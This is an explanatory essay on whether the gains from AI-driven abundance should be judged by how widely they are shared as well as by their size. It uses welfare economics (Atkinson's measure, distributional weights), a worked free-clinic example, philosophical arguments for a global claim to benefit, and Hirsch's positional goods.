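# Inclusion and participation in AI-driven abundance: why broad access to the benefits may matter as much as their total size

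## What is meant by AI-driven abundance, inclusion and participation?

AI-driven abundance is a large, lasting rise in output and fall in the cost of goods and services caused by artificial intelligence. The heads of several leading AI companies predict it, but even if they are right, not everyone would necessarily gain. A country's output can double while some of its people cannot use the new technology, own no part of it, lose their jobs to it and have no say in how it is run. The debate over inclusion and participation is about how much such exclusion reduces the value of the abundance.

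"Abundance" has a separate use in American politics. The "abundance agenda", a phrase that the journalist Derek Thompson introduced in *The Atlantic* in January 2022, is a programme for removing the rules and official failures that limit the supply of housing, energy and transport. An essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, traces its history, in which AI plays little part. The essay does express a hope, shared by the AI companies, that abundance could free people from depending on a lifetime of paid employment.

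### More output, lower prices, wider expertise

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, talks mostly about output. Fore (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* that Musk, in a September 2026 interview, described an "age of abundance" in which humanoid robots produce more goods and services than people could consume, and could build a castle for anyone who wanted one. Fore also notes that Musk has made such predictions for years and keeps postponing the date.

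Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, puts more weight on price. In March 2026 he spoke of making intelligence "too cheap to meter" and selling it as a utility, like water or electricity, according to Fortune (2026). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, similarly defined abundance in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) as AI that keeps improving, costs less and is worth more to its users. The day before that piece was published, OpenAI had cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent, to 20 cents per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word).

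AI-driven abundance would begin with cheaper intelligence, which is one input to the things people buy. It should greatly reduce the price of a legal letter, since most of what the client pays for is a lawyer's time. It should reduce the price of a flat much less, because land, materials and planning permission account for much of the cost. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) addresses this difference by predicting that energy as well as intelligence will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, after which people could in theory have anything else. Altman adds a condition in brackets, "and good governance", and much of the argument about sharing the benefits is about that condition.

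The promise also includes expertise. At the White House on 29 September 2026, Musk said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present, himself included, could get. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, notes that this depends on the technology becoming reliable, affordable and widely deployed, which nobody has yet shown at the scale Musk has in mind. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, emphasizes this part of the promise most. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. The Decoder, in *"Unlimited genius" for all*, judged the essay far more visionary than Altman's writing on the same theme. Amodei's more recent public appearances have focused on danger. When he and Altman addressed the United Nations in September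 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) led with their warnings about loss of control and misuse.

Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* summarises Musk's argument that more output will bring costs down until everyone can afford to live well. In April 2026 he added that the US government should send people "universal high income" cheques to deal with unemployment from AI, and that prices would not rise because output would grow much faster than the money supply. International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) reproduces the post. By standard reasoning, if the money supply grows by 10 percent, the quantity of goods grows by 30 percent and people spend at the same pace as before, prices fall by about 15 percent. This argument addresses inflation, but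 although robots may make the goods, Musk's proposal still depends on the government deciding to send the cheques.

### Scarcity, sufficiency and abundance

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, thinks economists have made words like these harder to use. On his blog, Continuations, he complains that people confuse what a technology could do with what happens once it exists. He proposes definitions that start from human needs and leave prices out.

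Economists usually call a thing scarce if its price is above zero. In the chapter *Scarcity* of *The World After Capital*, Wenger objects that this definition lets an owner make anything scarce by charging for it. He imagines a company, Global Air Ltd, that owns the atmosphere and charges people to breathe. Under the usual definition, air would become scarce even though there was as much of it as before. He therefore calls a thing scarce when there is less of it than people require to meet their needs, and he separates needs, such as water, from wants, such as champagne.

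He places sufficiency, where there is enough to meet everyone's needs, between scarcity and abundance. For example, the planet has enough land to house and feed everyone, but building homes and growing food still take a lot of physical resources, so neither is abundant. Digital information is much closer to abundance, since an extra copy costs nothing to make. On Continuations, he defines abundance more simply as meeting wants as well as needs, which he calls a far bigger and perhaps unlimited goal.

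Wenger also holds, as a central thesis of *The World After Capital*, that the world already has enough productive capital, meaning machines and buildings, to meet the needs of some 8 billion people. If he is right, hunger and untreated illness persist today mostly because food and treatment don't reach people, and more output alone would not end them. The thesis depends on what counts as a need, and he admits in the book's chapter *Needs* that agreeing on a list is hard and that his own is a first step.

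A weakness of Wenger's scheme is that its definition of scarcity, which was supposed to be about technology, is partly about distribution. Wenger counts food as scarce when people starve because farmers have not produced "(or made available)" enough of it. Famines can happen when there is sufficient food, a point that Developing Economics' *Advancing a research agenda of scarcity, abundance and sufficiency* (2017) credits to the economist Amartya Sen. Because of the bracketed words, a country with full granaries and starving people counts as being in scarcity, when it would otherwise have reached sufficiency. It is easier to use "abundance" for how much there is and how cheaply people can produce it, and other words for who gets it.

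### Access, inclusion and participation

Access means being able to obtain and use a technology, or the goods it makes cheaper. Price is the obvious barrier, but people may also lack an internet connection, a device, the right language or the necessary skills.

Inclusion means being among the people whose lives improve because of the technology. Access does not guarantee inclusion, since a student can have a free AI tutor and learn nothing from it. People can also be included without access. Villagers whose water is cleaner because engineers far away used AI to design a better filter are included, even if they have never used an AI system.

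Participation means taking part through work, through ownership or through decisions, as distinct from only receiving benefits.

- **Work.** People take part when they help to produce the output. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, a plan by OpenAI's chief executive and its chief scientist, reject automating everything as unfulfilling and dangerous, and expect that people's long-term role will include deciding what is worth doing. Someone who hopes, like the Niskanen Center's essayist, for freedom from compulsory jobs need not disagree. What that essay objects to is having to work, and a person can want to be rid of that while still wanting something useful to do.
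- **Ownership.** People take part when they hold assets that earn from AI, whether shares, land or a stake in a public fund. Wenger expects growth to go increasingly to the owners of capital, and Continuations stresses that few people own much of it now.
- **Decisions.** People take part when they have some power over how others build, deploy or govern the technology, for instance as voters, union members or residents. Choosing whether to use a product falls short of this. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that if AI is to be democratic, labs in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*.

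### How economists track the gains

Altman (2021) wrote in *Moore's Law for Everything* that a good life becomes affordable when a person gets more money or when prices fall. Economists measure the two separately.

The labour share and the capital share show how the financial gains from AI are divided. The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work, mainly as wages and benefits. The capital share is the part that goes to owners of assets as profit, interest and rent. Suppose a country earns 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If AI raises the total to 150 while the labour share falls from 60 to 40 percent, workers still receive 60 and the whole gain goes to owners. In 2021, Altman expected a shift of this sort and wrote that most people would end up worse off than before if public policy did not adapt.

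The price route shows up in consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a good is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. A person who would pay $100 for legal advice and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $80. If the advice becomes free, the surplus rises to $100, but the $20 drops out of gross domestic product (GDP), which counts goods at the prices people pay. This helps explain Altman's remark, reported by Fortune, that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world" of abundance. Consumer surplus is also an imperfect measure, because it values a good by what people would pay, and people with little money cannot offer much, however badly they need it.

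The two routes also conflict. When the price of an hour of a lawyer's time falls towards zero, the client saves the same amount that the lawyer loses in fees.

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use, that keeps improving, and that leads its users to invent further things with it. Because users do some of the inventing, access to the technology may affect the size of the gain. Electricity is the standard example, and Altman and Pachocki compare AI to it. They describe a rural American town in the 1920s where people hauled water and washed clothes by hand until the power lines came, and they acknowledge that many of the benefits reached people unevenly. The immediate gain was light at night, and larger gains came later, as more people had power and found new uses for it.

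### A free clinic

An invented case shows how the definitions work together. A town's clinic employs 20 people, whose combined pay is $1.2 million a year. Patients make 10,000 visits a year and pay $50 for each, and a national insurer covers the remaining $700,000. Nobody consults the town before a company opens a free AI clinic that gives care of the same quality, and the old clinic closes. The insurer pays the company $400,000 a year. The new clinic costs $100,000 a year to run, and the $300,000 profit goes to shareholders who live elsewhere. Visits rise to 15,000 a year because the $50 charge had put some people off.

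Access to care has improved, at least for residents who are comfortable being examined by a machine. Inclusion varies from person to person. A woman who used to skip appointments to save money is now included. A nurse who lost her job at the old clinic gets the same free care but is worse off until she finds other work. Residents do not participate in any form, since they supply no labour, own no shares and had no say in the change.

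Patients save $500,000 on the visits they already made. The 5,000 extra visits are each worth between nothing and $50 to the people who make them, say $25 on average, which adds $125,000. So consumer surplus rises by $625,000 while the staff lose $1.2 million, leaving the town $575,000 a year worse off. The insurer and the shareholders gain $300,000 each, so the country as a whole gains $25,000. If all 20 staff find equally good jobs, the national gain is $1,225,000, about fifty times as much, entirely because the displaced staff still have productive work.

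Small changes to the story would restore one kind of participation without the others. If the town owned a third of the company, it would receive $100,000 a year, a twelfth of the lost pay, and the nurse would still be out of work. If the company rehired five of the staff as supervisors at their old average pay, that would cost $300,000 and use up all the profit. A town council with the power to close the clinic, or to insist on a human nurse at night, would have a say in decisions but no income.

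### The claim in a weak and a strong form

The weak form of the claim is that, of two futures with the same total output, the one in which more people have access, inclusion and participation is better. Few people in the industry would deny it. OpenAI's *Our principles* lists "universal prosperity" among its aims, and Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* says that everyone can share in future abundance. The weak form still has practical consequences, because growth may not lead to sharing. In a February 2025 essay quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025), Altman conceded that technological progress tends to improve averages over the long run but that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined".

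The strong form of the claim, which is far more contentious, is that sharing matters as much as size, so a smaller gain that reaches most people can be worth as much as a much larger one that reaches few. One objection is that if output per person rose a hundredfold, someone who received only a hundredth of the average would still have as much as the average person has today, so size can make up for very unequal shares. But it cannot make up for a share of zero, and the calculation covers only income, not work or power.

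The strong form could be true in two ways. A given total may be worth much less when few people share in it, or the total may never grow as large unless many people take part. Koopman (2026) comes close to the second claim in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*. Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute and opposes the regulation Altman has called for, argues that living standards have only ever risen when everyday people used technology to improve daily life. He notes that an English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475, despite the art and invention of the years between, and that about one English child in three died before the age of five around 1800, against about one in 200 now. These figures fit his argument, but they do not separate the effect of wide use from everything else that changed after 1800, such as sanitation and vaccines.

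## Why should the sharing of a gain count as well as its size?

People who think that sharing matters as much as size usually give one of two reasons. One is that extra income does less good the more a person already has, so a gain that goes mostly to the rich does less good than an equal gain shared widely. The other is that people have a claim on the gain as a matter of justice. Both reasons often support the same policies, but they are open to different objections. The argument that growth will help the poor more than sharing ever could is a reply to the first reason but not to the second.

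### Extra income is worth less to people who have more

An extra $1,000 may decide whether a family on $10,000 a year can pay its rent, while a family on $1 million might not notice it. Governments usually count the two gains equally when they add up a policy's costs and benefits. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues for giving a dollar more weight when it goes to a poorer person, so that each weighted dollar represents the same amount of welfare.

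To do this, economists need a formula for how quickly money loses its value. The usual choice is the constant-relative-risk-aversion function:

u(y) = y^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or u(y) = ln y when ε = 1

Here y is a person's income, u is the welfare they get from it, and ε (epsilon) controls how fast extra income loses value. If ε is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone. If ε is 1, the logarithmic case, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If ε is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The name comes from the study of gambling, because a person with this function is equally cautious about betting a tenth of their income whether they are rich or poor.

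In 1970 the British economist Tony Atkinson used the function to compare whole distributions of income. He asked what income, if everyone had it, would be as good overall as the actual unequal incomes. This is the equally distributed equivalent income, E:

E = [ (y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) / n ]^(1/(1−ε))

When ε is 1, E is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n incomes. Atkinson then measured inequality, A, as the fraction by which E falls short of average income. E therefore equals average income multiplied by (1 − A), or size multiplied by equality. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, points out that a small percentage fall in equality cancels the same percentage rise in average income. In this framework, at least, sharing counts as much as size.

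### A tenfold gain for ten people

Suppose ten people each have an income of 10, and a new technology raises their total income from 100 to 1,000. One person gets the whole gain of 900 and now has 910, while the other nine still have 10 each.

Average income is now 100, a tenfold gain. But in the logarithmic case E is 10 × 91^(1/10), or about 15.7, so the gain is worth only as much as a 57 percent raise for everyone. With ε at 2, E is 10 ÷ (9/10 + 1/910), or about 11.1, so the gain is worth only as much as an 11 percent raise for everyone.

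If a tenth of the gain, 90, reaches the other nine, they have 20 each and the richest person has 820. E rises to about 29 in the logarithmic case and about 22 when ε is 2.

| Value of ε | Whole gain to one person | A tenth of the gain to the other nine | Gain split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 34.4 | 47.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 15.7 | 29.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 100 |

In the example's logarithmic case, giving everything to one person wastes about 84 percent of what the same total could have been worth. Making the total larger helps little. That person would need an income of 10,240, over a thousand times what they started with, to raise E as much as doubling everyone's income would. When ε is 2, no sum is large enough, because E can never rise above 11.1 while the other nine stay on 10.

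The same example also supports people who care mostly about size, because a small share of a very large gain can be better than an equal share of a small one. If a smaller technology had doubled the total and everyone had shared it equally, each person would have 20. The tenfold gain with a tenth passed on is better, at 29 or 22 depending on ε. It is better whatever the value of ε, because the nine have 20 in both cases and the tenth person has 820 instead of 20.

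Incomes in the example measure what people can buy, so lower prices also count as gains, and the case in which the nine get nothing is extreme. A later section covers the evidence on how much of an innovation's value usually reaches buyers.

### How fast does extra income lose its value?

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials use to appraise public projects, sets ε at 1.0 but also lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The 1.3 comes from *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008), which compared people's incomes with how happy they said they were, using six surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26. With ε at 1.26, the two unequal outcomes in the example are worth about 13 and 26 each.

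Six quite different surveys agree impressively closely, but they share a method that needs assumptions about how a number on a happiness scale relates to how well someone's life is going. Hammitt (2026), an economist at Harvard, points out that there is no objective way to compare two people's wellbeing, and that every method of estimating ε relies on strong assumptions that researchers do not always recognise. He concludes that people have to choose the weights by judgement. Creedy similarly treats ε as the values of an imaginary judge who looks at the distribution from outside.

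Atkinson suggested that people work out their own value of ε by imagining money carried from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and deciding how much could leak out before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. If the richer person has twice the poorer one's income, someone with an ε of 1 would approve of taking a dollar as long as at least 50 cents arrived. Someone with an ε of 2 would accept 25 cents, and someone with an ε of 0.2 would require about 87 cents.

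In the ten-person example, this gives extreme answers. The logarithmic judge would take a unit of income from the person with 910 even if about 99 percent of it were lost before it reached someone with 10. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to choose a lower ε, but the main result is not very sensitive to that choice. Even with ε at 0.5, well below the published estimates above, giving the whole gain to one person wastes about two thirds of its potential value.

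### The case for putting growth first

Redistribution may also slow growth, a loss that the leaky-bucket example leaves out. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made the best-known case for putting growth ahead of redistribution in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. *The Case for the Longer Term*, his essay summarising the book, argues that we should commit firmly to only two things, sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights.

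Cowen's argument relies on compounding. If a country adds two percentage points to its yearly growth rate, after 55.5 years its income is three times what it would have been. He says that if the United States had grown one percentage point a year more slowly between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico. He also holds that a person's wellbeing matters as much in a hundred years as it does today, so gains in the distant future count in full. He therefore opposes redistribution where it damages growth, either because high taxes discourage business or because poor people lose their benefits when they earn more. He supports transfers that help growth, such as programmes against malnutrition.

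A colleague of Cowen's who blogs as DBx (2018) goes further in *Quotation of the Day*, arguing that any time and resources spent on redistribution are lost to production. This seems too strong, because a cash transfer takes some administration but mostly changes who does the buying. The larger losses come from the effects on work and investment that Cowen describes.

A one-off loss of this kind would have to be very large to outweigh the benefit of sharing. In the ten-person example, suppose that passing on a tenth of the gain discourages the inventor and makes the gain smaller. In the logarithmic case, the gain could shrink from 900 to about 182, a loss of four fifths, before the group did better without sharing.

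Compounding makes a bigger difference. Suppose that sharing doubles what poorer people receive but permanently cuts the growth rate from 3 to 2 percent a year. They are better off for the first 71 years and worse off after that. If sharing cuts growth from 8 to 3 percent, which is closer to what some people expect from AI, they become worse off in under 15 years. Very fast growth from AI would therefore strengthen Cowen's argument, provided that sharing does slow growth permanently.

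This is the main point in dispute, and Cowen's essay doesn't estimate how much a given transfer reduces growth. A tax might make an economy 10 percent smaller without changing how fast it grows, in which case the gap would stay at 10 percent. Joshua Kim, a sociologist at Dartmouth, replied to Cowen by asking him to apply the idea to real choices such as funding community colleges or raising the minimum wage to $15. Cowen answered that sensible spending on education should raise growth, so there is less tension between growth and equity than Kim supposed. The same may be true of proposals to give more people useful AI tools.

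Kim also asked why today's poor should give something up so that our grandchildren, who will probably be much richer anyway, can be richer still. This question applies the declining value of income over time. HM Treasury's guidance on discounting uses ε for this, with a higher value giving less weight to income that arrives in a richer future. Cowen treats future wellbeing as fully important, but that doesn't make a future dollar as useful as a present one, and he concedes that a utilitarian has only "good but still modest reasons" to want more wealth beyond a certain level of comfort. His case depends on other things he expects wealth to bring, including more creativity, more discovery and kinder workplaces. The reviewer in the Cato Institute's 2019 discussion of his book, *Stubborn Attachments*, doubts that people would ever agree on what such a broad measure of wealth should include.

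The 71-year calculation also assumes that poorer people keep a constant share of the growing total. Cowen, comparing Denmark with Burkina Faso, thinks life in a much wealthier society is better for virtually everyone. That is a fair reading of the past, but the economies he has in mind needed most people's work. If AI does most of the work and poorer people's share keeps falling, they might wait much longer than 71 years, or for ever.

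### A very large total makes sharing cheap

A larger gain can also be easier to share. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that if AI compressed a century of technological progress into about a decade, average incomes would more than double, and that cheap AI and robot labour could raise them much further. Countries and companies might then be less inclined to fight over who gets most. A country could get more by accepting a smaller share of a huge total than it could expect from trying to win a race, particularly if the race makes it less likely that anyone reaches abundance safely.

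Each extra unit of income adds less to welfare as income rises, which strengthens this argument. Suppose two rivals have 10 each and AI will raise their combined income to 1,000. If they race, the winner gets 990 and the loser stays at 10. If welfare is logarithmic in income and each rival has an even chance of winning, the race is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 99.5, so either should accept any deal that offers more than a tenth of the total. A leader who is 90 percent sure of winning should still accept a guaranteed income of about 625.

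Someone who has gained a lot also loses little welfare by giving some of it away. In the ten-person example, when the richest person gives up 90 of their 900, the other nine together gain about sixty times as much welfare as the giver loses.

I expect this to influence some leaders, but it is a weak guarantee. It depends on leaders wanting income, and some may instead want to be ahead of their rivals or to have power over them, which a bigger total doesn't satisfy. Even when sharing costs them little, leaders can still choose not to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves warn that the wealth could end up in a few hands, and that governments protecting entrenched interests could limit how much abundance there is.

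### Do people have a claim to benefit?

So far we have treated sharing as a way to get more welfare out of a given total. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago who also replied to Cowen, doubts that comparing totals can settle everything. She would ask how much medical care we owe each person, much as she decides how much help she owes each student without weighing one student's progress against another's.

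In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Iason Gabriel and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world, including people who did nothing to develop advanced technologies, is entitled to benefit materially from them. They define these as technologies that could transform many parts of life and create enormous value, and they expect AI to be one.

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. To protect their business, they kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, hiding it under surgical cloths while they used it. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn published a similar device that he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice.

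The other invention is the three-point seat belt, which Nils Bohlin designed at Volvo in 1959. Volvo left the patent open so that other manufacturers could copy the belt without paying. The design spread quickly, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

The contrast shows how many lives can depend on an owner's decision. But the two cases are extremes, and most companies do something in between, such as selling the product. Volvo also made its money from cars, so it could afford to give away a seat belt design. A company that has spent billions of dollars on an AI model and has little else to sell would find that decision much harder.

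### Five arguments for the claim

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments for their claim. They acknowledge the limits of each and do not think any single one proves it.

Their argument from human rights starts with Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. They add that people have rights to basic goods such as food, health care and education. When a technology is the only way, or the best feasible way, to provide these goods, people have a claim to it. As technology improves, the standard of a decent life may rise, and the claim grows with it.

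They concede that AI does not yet meet the "only way" test for most uses. They also accept that governments usually have the first duty to protect human rights, but they think that when governments fail, the duty can pass to whoever is able to help. The argument applies only until everyone's basic needs are met, so it gives no one a claim to a share of further abundance.

The argument from beneficence has no such limit. A strict consequentialist, who thinks we must always do whatever produces the best results, would require developers to spread the benefits as widely as they can. Many people find that too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a milder principle: if you can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice, you should.

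The obvious difficulty is that advanced AI is very expensive to build. They reply that we should judge the cost relative to the gain, which could be vast. But if a large enough gain makes any cost count as minor, the mild principle becomes nearly as demanding as the strict one, which is some of the trouble they were trying to avoid. They acknowledge that other philosophers think the absolute cost always matters. A better reply might be that most of the expense comes before the technology exists, and sharing it afterwards can cost much less.

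The argument from luck of birth is about fairness. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than a child born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to deserve the difference. If it is unfair for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, those who have been lucky should help to correct this. This view, known as luck egalitarianism, applies to everyone and does not require a theory of how the inequality came about.

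Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that lucky people should share technology and not simply money, because access to technology shapes a country's prospects for decades and transfers of money on the necessary scale aren't happening. They admit that many people who see the unfairness still doubt that it creates a duty to act, especially an enforceable one.

The argument from shared knowledge is probably the most specific to AI. Every invention draws on what earlier generations discovered, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh trace modern AI back to the logic of Leibniz and Boole. Modern AI also depends on people working now, including teachers, miners, taxpayers and everyone who wrote the text that developers use for training. They argue that those who draw on shared knowledge should give something back.

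The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people who merely happen to benefit from a public good do not have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that AI companies don't merely happen to benefit, since they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. They have more trouble showing that everyone contributes, and give young children and the inhabitants of remote islands as difficult cases. One solution is that humanity owns the earth's natural resources in common, so companies that use them owe everyone a return. The other is the practical argument that paying everyone is fairest because nobody can work out who contributed what. Neither argument determines how much each person should get.

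Finally, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue from justice in the world economy. Countries trade under common rules, powerful institutions enforce those rules, and people cannot opt out of the effects. Many philosophers think such a system has to be fair to everyone in it, as a national government has to be fair to its citizens. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the system is plainly unfair, and point to trade rules that favour rich countries and to the 650 million people who go hungry. They conclude that companies that have done well out of the system, and have the power to improve it, owe some of the benefit to others.

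Philosophers disagree about how much justice requires across borders, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the present system fails to meet even the less demanding standards. Because their argument depends on existing injustice, it would be much weaker in a fairer world.

Together, the five arguments can persuade more people, and support more people's claims, than any one of them alone. Someone who rejects luck egalitarianism may still accept human rights, and someone whose basic needs are met may still have a claim through shared knowledge. This breadth also makes the conclusion vague. The conclusion is that everyone should get "something significant", and the amount depends on how badly off people are, how large the gain is and what others are already doing.

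### A claim to benefit is not a right to govern

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish their claim from the idea that people have a right to decide how a technology is governed. They think such a right probably exists too, but do not argue for it.

A company or a government could therefore give people everything the claim requires without consulting them. The claim is to inclusion, since people must actually experience the benefit, but not to participation. Free services or a share of the profits would satisfy it, even if they came from a company over which people had no influence. A later section discusses whether people should also have a say, and how.

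A claim to some benefit is also very different from a claim to come out ahead, since the nurse in the free-clinic example benefited without coming out ahead.

### Inventors, incentives and compatriots

The most direct objection is that inventors deserve what they create. The Chamberlens left no mother worse off than if forceps had never existed, so it may seem that they were free to keep the invention to themselves. Anyone who condemns them must believe that the mothers had some claim to help, which is the point in dispute.

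Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of authors, and that people who contribute more may deserve more. But they reject an exclusive right to the benefits. Owning something means that everyone else has a duty to leave it alone, and they ask how one person's invention could impose that duty on the whole world without anyone's agreement. They also note how much luck goes into discovery, as when a stray Petri dish led to penicillin. Their argument seems right, but it leaves room for inventors to keep a very large share.

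Even if inventors deserve no special reward, they may stop inventing if they cannot profit, and then there is less for everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this, and say that the rules should give developers a fair return while spreading the benefits. The disagreement is about how much return is enough. Patents are one compromise, since they let an inventor profit for a limited time and then open the invention to all. The Chamberlens kept their secret for far longer than a modern patent lasts.

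Others object to including everyone. Many people think that a government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, and that a country whose taxpayers funded the research should benefit first. These views support serving compatriots first, but they don't justify giving others nothing. Even the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who is cautious about global justice, thinks we owe some minimal concern to anyone threatened by starvation or easily preventable disease.

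A larger gain is also easier to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that about one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them the full $3 would cost under $900 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the world's output. If AI makes the world several times richer, countries could strongly favor their own citizens and still afford this. The conflict between domestic and foreign needs is sharper over things that remain scarce, such as advanced chips, because each one sent abroad leaves one fewer at home.

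### Standing as equals

All of this concerns who gets how much, but some philosophers think that justice is also about how people treat one another. Elizabeth Anderson argued in her 1999 article "What Is the Point of Equality?" that the aim of equality is to end relationships in which some people dominate or look down on others. The article attacks luck egalitarianism, which she thought insulted the people it meant to help by compensating them for being unfortunate. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite her in a footnote to their argument from luck of birth, which is awkward because she was criticizing a similar view.

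Nancy Fraser, an American critical theorist, sets a similar standard, which she calls parity of participation. It holds that people should be able to deal with one another as peers. For that they need enough money to be independent and institutions that treat them with equal respect, and her later work adds a political voice. On this view, even a generous payment can fall short of justice, for instance if it marks its recipients as having nothing to contribute.

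Material goods still matter to this kind of equality. Adam Smith observed that in eighteenth-century Britain even a poor labourer needed a linen shirt and leather shoes to appear in public without shame. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that some technologies now play the same role. A tenant without an AI system to help with a dispute may be at a disadvantage against a landlord who has a very good one, even if the tenant's income is adequate.

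By Atkinson's measure, it is better for nine people to have 20 and one to have 820 than for all ten to have 20. Creedy notes that some people would object to a gain that only the richest person receives. Anderson and Fraser supply a possible reason, which is that the person with 820 may be able to buy the houses the others live in, or pay for the campaigns of the people who make the rules. We can't tell from the incomes alone whether this will happen, because it depends on what the law lets money buy. Anderson accepts quite large differences in income, as long as the rich cannot turn them into power over everyone else.

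## Why might growing abundance still feel like scarcity?

A person's income can rise while everyday life gets harder. This could happen in an AI boom because growth does not increase the supply of everything. Homes near work, places at the best schools and senior jobs stay limited, and people with more money can outbid people with less. People also need more to live normally as those around them have more. If both points are right, people whose incomes grow more slowly than everyone else's can end up owning more but able to do less than before.

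### Goods that growth cannot multiply

In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international think tank, published *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that rising production would exhaust natural resources and pollute the planet. Four years later the economist Fred Hirsch described a different limit in *Social Limits to Growth*. He distinguished the material economy, where higher productivity can keep increasing the supply of things like food and clothes, from the positional economy, where it can't.

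A positional good is one whose value depends on how much of it others have. The University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche* reproduces Hirsch's definition, which covers goods, services, jobs and social relationships that are either scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" or get worse as more people use them. Geography limits how many homes can have a view of the harbour, and social convention gives each school only one head teacher. A quiet road becomes less pleasant as more people drive on it.

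Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) takes its title from Hirsch's best-known image, a crowd trying to watch something. Anyone can see more by standing on tiptoe, but once everyone does it, they all have the same view as before and are less comfortable. Growth can make such contests more expensive, because as people spend a smaller share of their income on food and clothes, they have more left to bid against one another. In his chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch concludes that no amount of growth can satisfy people's desire for distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions.

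Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, agrees with Hirsch that Americans will never all have a holiday home in the Hamptons or a child at Harvard. But Lee thinks people should learn to live with this, and that Hirsch never showed why it was a problem to solve. That seems right about holiday homes, but it is less convincing about a flat within an hour of the only hospital hiring nurses, because a nurse may need that flat to work.

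Lee also thinks Hirsch's definition is too broad, and uses college as his example. Hirsch had pointed out that as more people got degrees, employers began to require them for jobs that once needed only a high-school diploma. Hirsch's son Donald, writing 25 years after the book in a reflection that the University of Ferrara also publishes, partly sides with the critics. If a modern economy needs skills at every level, more education makes everyone richer and is not zero-sum. But employers can still use qualifications as a filter long after the extra study has stopped helping them identify who would do the job well.

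Education is therefore partly positional, and AI will probably affect its positional and non-positional parts differently. Donald Hirsch mentions an early sign of this from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which stressed when it put its course materials online for anyone to use that this was not the same as an MIT education. An excellent free AI tutor could teach calculus to far more people without adding any places at MIT.

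Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, objected to the idea that growth only pushes up the price of scarce positional goods. That is a fair objection to so strong a claim. A vaccine, for example, protects a child just as well when every other child has had it, and usually better. If AI mostly produces gains like this, positional goods will matter less than Hirsch feared.

Some of the scarcity also results from policy choices. More homes can fit on the same city-centre land if governments relax the rules that limit building, which is a main aim of the American "abundance agenda". Alexander Nicholas of the XPRIZE foundation, writing in Diplomatic Courier in June 2026, puts housing first in a list of essentials that governments and companies should deliberately make cheaper. But adding homes takes years even where voters agree to it, and AI could raise incomes much faster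 than builders can keep up.

### A pay rise that goes to the landlord

Suppose a household earns 100 and pays 40 in rent, leaving 60 for everything else. A boom raises its income to 120, but the rent on the same flat rises to 64, leaving 56. If other prices stay the same, the household is poorer despite a 20 percent pay rise. It breaks even if other prices fall by about 7 percent. If AI makes everything else 10 percent cheaper, the 56 buys what about 62 did before, and the household is slightly better off.

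Rent might rise this much just because other people did better. Suppose everyone looking for a flat in the area is willing to pay 40 percent of their income, and most of them now earn 160, up from 100. They will offer 64. Our household has to match that, which takes 53 percent of its income. Its entire pay rise of 20 goes to the owner of the flat, along with another 4.

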